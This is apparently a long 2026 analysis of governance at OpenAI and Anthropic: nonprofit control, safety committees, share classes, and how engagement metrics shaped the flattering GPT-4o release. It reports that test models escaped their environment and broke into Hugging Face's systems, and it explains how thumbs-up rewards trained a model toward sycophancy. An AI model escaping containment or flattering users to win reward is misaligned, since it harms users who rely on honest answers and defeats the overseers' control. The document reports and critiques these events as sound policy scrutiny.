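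But the clause on teenagers is separate from the one on safety and security and doesn't repeat that clause's ban on considering profits. A lawyer for the company could argue that the attorneys general wrote a separate promise because they didn't think the main rule covered such harms. The SSC's job also points to a narrower reading. It oversees safety and security "with respect to model development and deployment," and OpenAI's framework for judging whether models are safe to release focuses on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

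The phrase would probably cover a version of the flattering chatbot that told patients to stop taking their medicine. It would be much harder to apply to a version that merely praised weak business plans, and harder still to apply to a reminder that brought users back every morning. Most tuning for engagement is more like the last two examples. The directors would have only their balancing duty for such changes, and *Drakes Landing* leaves the balance to them.

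The published agreement also doesn't name anyone to judge whether a product decision raises a safety issue. If the product team treats an A/B test as routine, the directors and the SSC might not hear about it. The SSC could address this by asking to see sycophancy results before each release. The agreement treats every decision SSC members make in that role as a safety and security issue, so OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that a safeguard the SSC had required was purely commercial.

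Where the mission-only rule applies, it bars directors from optimizing metrics for shareholders' sake, but they can still treat user numbers as a measure of public benefit. OpenAI told Bonta that it was delivering on its mission by making AI freely available, and cited ChatGPT's more than 500 million users. A director who accepts that view can support a more engaging chatbot because it spreads the benefits of AI more widely. Similarly, a director who believes humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of its rivals can support an early release on mission grounds.

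OpenAI's history is another reason not to expect too much from the rule. Before October 2025, the mission took legal priority over profit in every decision, yet OpenAI still pursued its $100 million revenue target in 2022 and released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The old priority may have prevented other decisions that never became public, but it didn't reliably guide the people tuning the product.

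The agreement barely addresses pressure from customers or rivals. Its one provision on racing requires the company to publish the Charter. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding. The promise also wouldn't apply if OpenAI's leaders thought the rival ahead of them was careless, which is when they would feel the most pressure to race.

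### How the safety committee has used its powers

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, though he can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and had held up other releases by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company hadn't pushed back. Kolter was the person best placed to know, and his testimony is the clearest public evidence that an insulated owner's representatives have slowed an AI developer's releases.

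The reported testimony leaves out which models were involved, how long the delays lasted and what the committee was worried about, so the absence of pushback is hard to interpret. Management may respect the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for short delays that barely affected OpenAI's business. Refusing to release a finished model while a rival was taking OpenAI's customers would be a much harder test. Nothing in the testimony suggests that either request concerned sycophancy or engagement.

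Not For Private Gain credits the committee for the delays but doubts that the nonprofit is equipped to supervise the company. In September 2026 all of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter were also directors of the company. They had the power to replace the company's board, but would have had to remove themselves from it. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

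Overlap between the two boards can also keep the nonprofit better informed. OpenAI's old nonprofit board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had come out, and directors who also sit on the company's board are less likely to be so badly informed. But they hear about the company in meetings where shareholders' returns are a legitimate concern, and then have to set those returns aside when they meet as the nonprofit. The agreement requires annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on how to keep the two duties apart.

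Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer, as are Nubank and BNY, the banks led by David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026. Customers benefit from cheaper models and quick releases, and these directors may be uncomfortable delaying a product their own companies plan to use. The ties don't all create a preference for engagement, since a bank mostly wants accurate answers.

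A lack of staff may be a bigger obstacle to oversight than the directors' loyalties. The SSC consists of part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations. At the trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety."

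The nonprofit could apparently get more help. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the staff, technology and research that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So unless the committee has staff that OpenAI hasn't disclosed, its shortage of staff is due more to the nonprofit's own choices than to a lack of money or legal rights. Trained reviewers who could read conversations and question A/B tests would bring the committee much closer to product decisions.

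In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain asks whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier warning signs, and whether the committee had any part in the decisions that preceded the break-in. OpenAI hasn't publicly answered either question, but it has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents by mid-September.

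If the committee didn't know about the warnings, its power to halt releases was of no use, because the models did the damage before release. Better reporting and more staff would help in that case. If the committee did know and let the tests continue, the problem was its judgment, and different members might help.

### A new director and a missing report

On September 9, after Not For Private Gain had written its review, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. Christiano helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

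The appointment met a requirement that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls the appointment the "bare minimum" and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the Hugging Face incident. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still also sit on the for-profit company's board.

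OpenAI probably wanted more than reassurance when it chose Christiano for its board. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but called these rough personal estimates. He wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior and results they can verify.

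His arrival gives the committee more expertise and a second member who isn't on the company's board. It doesn't by itself give the committee any staff. His stated priority is catastrophic risk, though he may well care about flattery too, since he worries about systems that learn to pursue reward instead of what people want. Nothing in his statement suggests the committee will start reviewing ordinary product changes.

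The agreement also requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Counting from the restructuring, the first was due by late October 2026. OpenAI hadn't published it when Not For Private Gain completed its review in September. The group wants the report to define "safety and security," describe the delays that Kolter mentioned and state what resources the SSC has. The agreement requires none of those details, so OpenAI could comply with a report mainly about its charitable grants and how many people use its products.

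### The planned share listing

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) adds that Anthropic was then overtaking OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening. Every team at OpenAI therefore had a reason to show growth before the company went public.

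In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying the remaining safety work made it "an ill-advised moment." If that was the real reason, OpenAI delayed its access to capital for the sake of its mission. But Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, notes that the expected date had been 2027 for months. In June Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Safety may have become an additional reason to wait, but it doesn't seem to have changed the date. OpenAI could also afford to wait, having raised $122 billion in March.

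The California agreement has no provision that ends the nonprofit's powers when the company goes public. The right to appoint directors and the approval rights last as long as the nonprofit holds its Class N shares. The mission-only rule is in the public-benefit section of the company's certificate, which the company can't amend without the nonprofit's consent. Under the agreement, the SSC also keeps its authority to halt releases, and the nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making any material change to it.

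These terms cover what should happen, but OpenAI hasn't published the share structure it plans to use. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's separate contract will survive the listing. The contract's survival is less certain because outsiders haven't seen its terms. Underwriters or large investors might ask the nonprofit to give up some of its rights in exchange for a higher price, much as earlier investors asked for a new structure. The nonprofit's board could agree, subject to the 21-day notice and any challenge from the attorneys general.

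If OpenAI went public, investors could more easily sue over how its directors balance their duties, because the minimum stake required to sue would fall from about $17 billion in shares to $2 million. An investor who met that minimum could sue if they thought OpenAI was giving up too much profit or neglecting its users.

A listing would also give OpenAI a daily share price. The foundation wouldn't have to respond to it, but almost all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so its directors would see within hours how a delayed model or a drop in weekly users had affected the money available for grants.

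## Investors, founders and the trust at Anthropic

Anthropic has already gone public, as OpenAI is planning to do. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold $93.5 billion of stock to the public, and that seven technology companies had privately bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock.

Outside investors have less say over Anthropic now than before they paid this money. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the seven directors, and a company owned by seven co-founders controls the election of the other three. The trust is much stronger against outside shareholders than against the founders, who run Anthropic day to day and can reportedly overrule the trust if employees back them. Whoever controls the board is also responsible for about $900 billion in existing spending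 commitments, nearly all for computing.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and staff | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
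| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

General votes cover most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders keep their 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic sells. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could also give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how Class F votes.

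Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders can decide that vote. If no majority of them agrees, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shares. Class F lapses once fewer than three of the seven have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. After Class F lapses, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a single election could replace only about a third of it.

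### What changed with the listing

Some criticism of the trust concerns older rules. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the charter as it stood in early October. At that time, investors with voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi, and common shareholders elected two, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

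Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either the investors' director or 61% of the board. The trust could elect at most four of the seven directors, or 57%, so its directors couldn't have made those decisions alone. Anthropic had dropped this rule by September 2026, although loops suspects that an unpublished agreement still gave the investors' director some powers. The listing then removed the investors' separate seat. The general vote, which the founders dominate, now elects all three directors outside the trust's control.

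The trust had the right to elect four directors from February 2026, but Jay Kreps left the board in May and the trust still hadn't filled his seat in early October. That left the trust without a majority, since it had elected three of the remaining directors and shareholders had elected the other three. The chief executive broke ties, so for several months Dario Amodei could have decided a dispute that split the board along those lines. The trust may have had good reasons for the delay.

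Critics have also worried that shareholders could remove the trust, which some accounts say would take 85% of the shares. loops found no provision in the September charter that let shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops presumes that the trust agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, but Anthropic hadn't published that agreement, so outsiders couldn't check the 85% figure.

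Class F would change any such vote. If an 85% rule still applied and counted the founders' 50.1%, outside shareholders could never reach 85% without the founders, who would themselves need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach it.

Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve new voting power for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the change was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, and that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. OpenAI's investors had accepted a similar bargain a year earlier.

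### When shareholders want faster growth

On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker asked who can say no when Anthropic's mission and commercial interests conflict. That depends on who is pushing for growth.

Suppose large Class A shareholders want Anthropic to abandon its pledge to keep Claude free of advertising, and the trustees object. The shareholders can propose a resolution or nominate candidates for the three seats that the trust doesn't fill. If any four founders oppose them, they lose. If the founders side with them or can't agree, the shareholders can win all three seats, but they will still face four directors elected by the trust.

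Buying the company wouldn't get around this. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs both board and shareholder approval, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block a merger. Shareholders could also sue, but after *Drakes Landing* a carefully considered refusal to carry advertising would be hard to challenge.

The trust's side therefore wins on votes, provided its directors agree with it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and choose and remove directors, but they can't order anyone to keep advertising out of Claude. If their directors came around to the shareholders' view, the trustees would have to replace them.

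Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO*, an analysis of the final prospectus, that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could again be left with three directors against three.

The Reuters report that KSL carried concludes that Anthropic has insulated itself from investor pressure. That seems right as far as formal control goes. Directors who turn down profitable advertising have little reason to fear that angry shareholders will remove them. Those shareholders can still sell, but the lower share price would have to affect the company without threatening directors' seats.

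### When the founders want faster growth

The founders may want to hurry even if no shareholder asks them to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can help build better models. A founder who agrees could cut short a product's testing or push for revenue to pay for more computing, believing that the mission requires it.

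The founders also have the advantage of already being in charge. Dario Amodei runs the company, and Daniela Amodei is its president and the chair of its board. Executives and staff decide how to train, price and release Claude, and their decisions go ahead unless someone tells the trustees or their directors. A dispute over an ordinary A/B test would probably never reach them.

If the trust's directors do hear about it and object, they can outvote the other three. They could tell management to slow down, or replace the chief executive. The founders can't use their 50.1% to stop them at this stage, because Class F has no vote on the directors the trust elects.

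The founders would next ask the employees for support. Mowshowitz writes that the two groups together can overrule the trust. In the filing's cover pages, Anthropic says only that the employees' Class E votes cover "certain limited matters," so the danger to the trust depends on which matters those are and how many employees have to agree. If a vote could remove the trust's directors, the trust would keep its majority only with the employees' consent. If employees could only settle a particular dispute, the trust's directors would keep their seats and could object again later.

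If Anthropic's staff backed Dario Amodei as solidly as OpenAI's backed Altman in 2023, the founders would easily win such a vote. A formal vote might still be better than what happened at OpenAI, because employees could object without threatening to leave and break up the company. They might also side with the trust, since many of them joined Anthropic because they worry about AI's risks. But Class E gives a vote on the trust's power to people whose wealth rises with the share price.

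Ben & Jerry's is a cautionary example for this kind of arrangement. When Unilever owned the brand, it had independent directors who were supposed to guard its social mission. They tried to stop sales in territories that Israel controls. Boycotts followed in July 2021, and Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the next few months, according to Fortune (2026), though other factors may have contributed to the fall. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave its Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there. It later spun off its ice cream businesses. Fried and Reiter, whose analysis Fortune describes, argue that the directors' actions backfired entirely.

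Anthropic's trust is better placed in one respect. Its directors are a majority of the top board, whereas Ben & Jerry's directors sat below a parent company that could overrule them. Unilever also got around those directors by transferring the sales rights to someone else. The charter that loops describes required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would make that tactic harder to use by surprise. Still, the people who bore the cost of the Ben & Jerry's directors' decision found a way to overrule them, and at Anthropic those people would be the founders and employees.

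Even if the trust won every vote, the founders could leave and many employees might follow. The listing changes this threat a little because Anthropic's shares trade every day. A boardroom fight might lower the share price, but it wouldn't cancel anyone's only chance to sell. OpenAI's employees had reason to fear losing that chance in 2023.

### Who the trustees are

The trust has places for five trustees, and four were serving when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

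Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms with no limit on renewals. A trustee who wanted to confront management would need colleagues' support both to act and to be sure of another term. The trustees also have to notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei can sit on that committee because Nasdaq exempts companies like Anthropic from the usual rule that its members be independent. The notice gives her, as a founder, an early chance to argue against a candidate, though not a veto.

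Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise." Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the four trustees' careers mostly support his view. The board's safety and risk committee is similar. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But OpenAI's safety committee includes two AI researchers, Kolter and Christiano.

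How much technical expertise the trustees need depends on the trust's job. To choose directors who will stand up to a chief executive, they need to judge people and institutions. Bernanke has run an organization that has to make unpopular decisions, and Narasimhan leads a company that must test its products before selling them. Either could ask why a chatbot agrees with its users so often without knowing how to train a model. But someone has to notice the problem in the test results first, and part-time trustees without technical staff would depend on management to tell them.

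*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and suggests that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than formal safety rules do. The point about influence is weaker now that investors have lost their seat, but the complaint about opacity is stronger because, as of early October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. loops raises the possibility that the voting agreement commits the trust to choosing its directors in certain ways, which would make the trust less independent than its share suggests.

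### The computing bill

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's amended filing put its computing commitments at $895.4 billion. Zinner reports that, according to the final prospectus, about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and the rest over a much longer period.

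Anthropic took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter. At that rate, it would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's payments, and would need more than 13 years to take in the full amount, so it clearly expects to grow much larger.

Mowshowitz calculated in October that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing after fees. Together these sums are about three and a half times the payments due in the first year. Anthropic also has salaries and other costs to pay, but over the next year or so its board could turn down a lot of revenue without running out of cash. That is a lot of slack for an AI developer, and most of the new money came from people who can't vote the directors out.

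The slack shrinks in later years if revenue doesn't grow as planned. Anthropic orders computing capacity long before it expects to use it, which makes sense because it recently ran short. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. But an order placed in 2026 limits what a board can do in 2029. If the trust elected directors who wanted a smaller, slower company, the company would still owe for the capacity it had ordered. The directors might be able to renegotiate or resell some of it, depending on the contracts.

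These commitments pressure Anthropic to earn revenue, but they don't determine how. The pressure would be more harmful if sales to businesses fell short and Anthropic turned to advertising or heavier consumer use to make up the difference.

### Suppliers that own shares

Several of the companies to which Anthropic will owe this money also own part of it. Zinner describes the following ties.

| Company | Stake or recent purchase | Financing tied to Anthropic |
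| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 14.6% of the stock | Earlier notes, which converted into shares |
| Google | 13.4%, including about $10 billion of new shares | Up to $10 billion more, with conditions |
| AMD | $2.5 billion of new shares | Up to $2.5 billion more as its chips reach set milestones |
| Broadcom | About $1 billion of new shares | Loans to help pay the rent on computing equipment |

The underwriters later bought extra shares, which slightly reduced both percentages. Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC also bought shares in the private sale.

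All of the new shares are Class N, so none of these companies can vote on Anthropic's directors. A supplier could in theory sell its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, who would usually hold voting Class A stock. That would spread the public's 49.9% over more shares without changing the founders' majority.

The suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't. The contracts set out when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries release payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner adds that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Lenders and landlords in any industry would want similar terms.

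Anthropic's suppliers have a common interest in its growth because they gain from both its orders and its share price. A decision to train fewer models would reduce both gains. Google's interests are more mixed, because Claude competes with its Gemini models. Anthropic also has several large suppliers, so it should be harder for any one of them to gain the influence that Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

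The listing also made conditional financing less important. Before it, Google had conditionally offered another $20 billion, and AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Their purchases turned half of that $25 billion into unconditional cash. The remaining $12.5 billion is about a tenth of what Anthropic kept from the listing, so its conditions matter far less than SoftBank's did to OpenAI in 2025.

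AMD's milestones depend on getting chips delivered and running, so they would also push Anthropic to expand faster. They give Anthropic no direct reason to make its chatbot more engaging.

### Staff paid in shares

The share price can still influence decisions through the people who make them. On November 27, eight days after trading began, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, used stock options to buy 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold them for roughly $75 million. *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (Rao, 2026) lists about 2 million shares and 11.1 million options that he still held directly. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the value of those holdings by about $13 million. This gives Rao a much stronger incentive than any the trustees have, though it doesn't show that he puts the share price ahead of the mission.

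The founders have even more at stake. Their Class F shares pay them nothing, but each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the $83 offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. That weakens the personal motive, though a founder who plans to fund good causes may want the gift to be as large as possible. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its Public Benefit Fund. A higher share price would mean more money for charity, as at the OpenAI Foundation.

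As in Stein's model, voting control doesn't remove this pressure, and investors' expectations are already high. Mowshowitz called Anthropic's revenue growth of about 45% during the third quarter "not good growth," partly because the company had struggled against OpenAI and others. If investors react the same way, a product change that slows growth by a few percentage points could make thousands of employees poorer within a day.

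Anthropic could follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice and pay the people who evaluate Claude's behavior more in cash and less in stock, so that they lose less by recommending a delay. But they would also have less financial reason to stay if a rival offered them shares.

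## How labs with different owners handled user engagement

OpenAI was still under full nonprofit control when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI and the New York Times later described how the release happened, so we can compare the company's account with what employees told reporters.

### How thumbs-up clicks changed GPT-4o

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that these signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

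OpenAI's April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on thumbs-up clicks, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If clicks count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If they count for more than a third, the flattering answer scores higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery even though nobody asked for it.

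OpenAI had relied on users' preferences well before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this method did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. Some employees warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

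For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the testing that followed, based on the Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

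The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some had said only that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, whoever approved the release could have known that sycophancy was the problem.

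In both accounts, good A/B results outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI also did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although under its written guidelines they were not supposed to flatter users. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and users soon shared examples of ChatGPT's responses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of them. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and told a user who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

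That earlier version, GG, was also sycophantic, though less so than the model OpenAI had withdrawn. Altman had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and GG was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of users to GG because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding.

Neither account mentions the nonprofit's board taking part in releasing or withdrawing HH. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, which left the model's personality to the product staff. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look good. This could do more for users than a change to the board, because it gives people close to the product a reason to refuse a release. But Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only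 summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

Neither account contains much evidence that investors wanted HH. The habit of judging ChatGPT by its return rate came from inside the company. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, which was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. Turley had previously worked at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart. OpenAI needed people who could run a popular product, and those people brought the usual product metrics with them.

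A charitable reading is that OpenAI did not want to embarrass itself but trusted a bad measurement and thought the A/B test showed that users were better off. Its behavior later that year, when it understood the danger, is better evidence of how much it valued engagement.

### From "Code Orange" to "code red"

OpenAI declared an internal "code orange" in spring 2025 to deal with sycophancy and another in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

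Turley announced the second one to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this to four employees with access to the company's Slack. OpenAI's spokesperson told them that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

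A 5% target isn't necessarily harmful, since OpenAI could meet it by making ChatGPT faster or more reliable. But Turley's complaint about connecting with users suggests that personality was part of the plan. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that, on average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. A count of daily users can therefore rise along with the number of people who are doing badly, though the study doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, since lonely people may talk to it more.

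OpenAI had also examined a sample of conversations after releasing GPT-5 in August. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The 5% counts a person who talks to ChatGPT every night because they think it is conscious the same as a person who uses it to check a spreadsheet.

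The pressure behind the memo came mainly from rivals. Google's Gemini app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Slower growth also threatened OpenAI's funding, because the company had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure. Owners whom investors couldn't outvote still had to worry about rivals and funding.

In December Altman declared a "code red." *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals," the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. One person who had worked on that model described its effect on engagement as a "wow" bump. Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst side effects. The company says it changed its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much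 influence, and balances this feedback with expert review.

So OpenAI returned to the same source of data within eight months, with more safeguards and a stronger commercial reason to use it. Outsiders can't easily judge whether those safeguards were good enough. ChatGPT still missed an internal goal of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Techmeme's *OpenAI missed an internal goal of reaching 1B weekly active ChatGPT users* (2026).

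### Advertising in ChatGPT

The code red also delayed OpenAI's advertising plans, as Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* reports. For a few weeks, OpenAI prioritized competing for users over a new source of revenue.

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in the United States for adults on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of a conversation, the user's past chats and their past responses to ads. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users it believes are under 18, or near conversations about health, mental health or politics. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

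Before the test, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) stated that advertisers would have no influence on answers and that "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The promise about time spent does not cover return visits, the metric that favored HH. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) had said that the company does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise while tuning ChatGPT to bring people back for two minutes every morning.

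OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the annual rate had reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether this pace can last.

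In August, ads still brought in only about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $40 billion a year according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). The rule about sensitive topics also weakens the link between ads and emotional dependence, because ads can't appear in a conversation about someone's depression. But a person who comes back every day for comfort may also ask which mattress to buy, and OpenAI earns money from that question.

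### Erotica and the teen version

In October 2025, Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives several reasons. Engineers had trouble keeping illegal scenarios out of the model's answers. Employees doubted the feature served the company's mission, and advisers feared unhealthy attachments. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside."

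OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The company's age-prediction system also mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

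The Next Web suggests that investors' objection to OpenAI's erotic chatbot may have been decisive, and doesn't mention the nonprofit's board. If the objection was decisive, pressure from investors protected users. Investors wanted OpenAI to sell more to businesses, and the chatbot would have made that harder. An owner who could ignore investors completely would have been freer to launch it.

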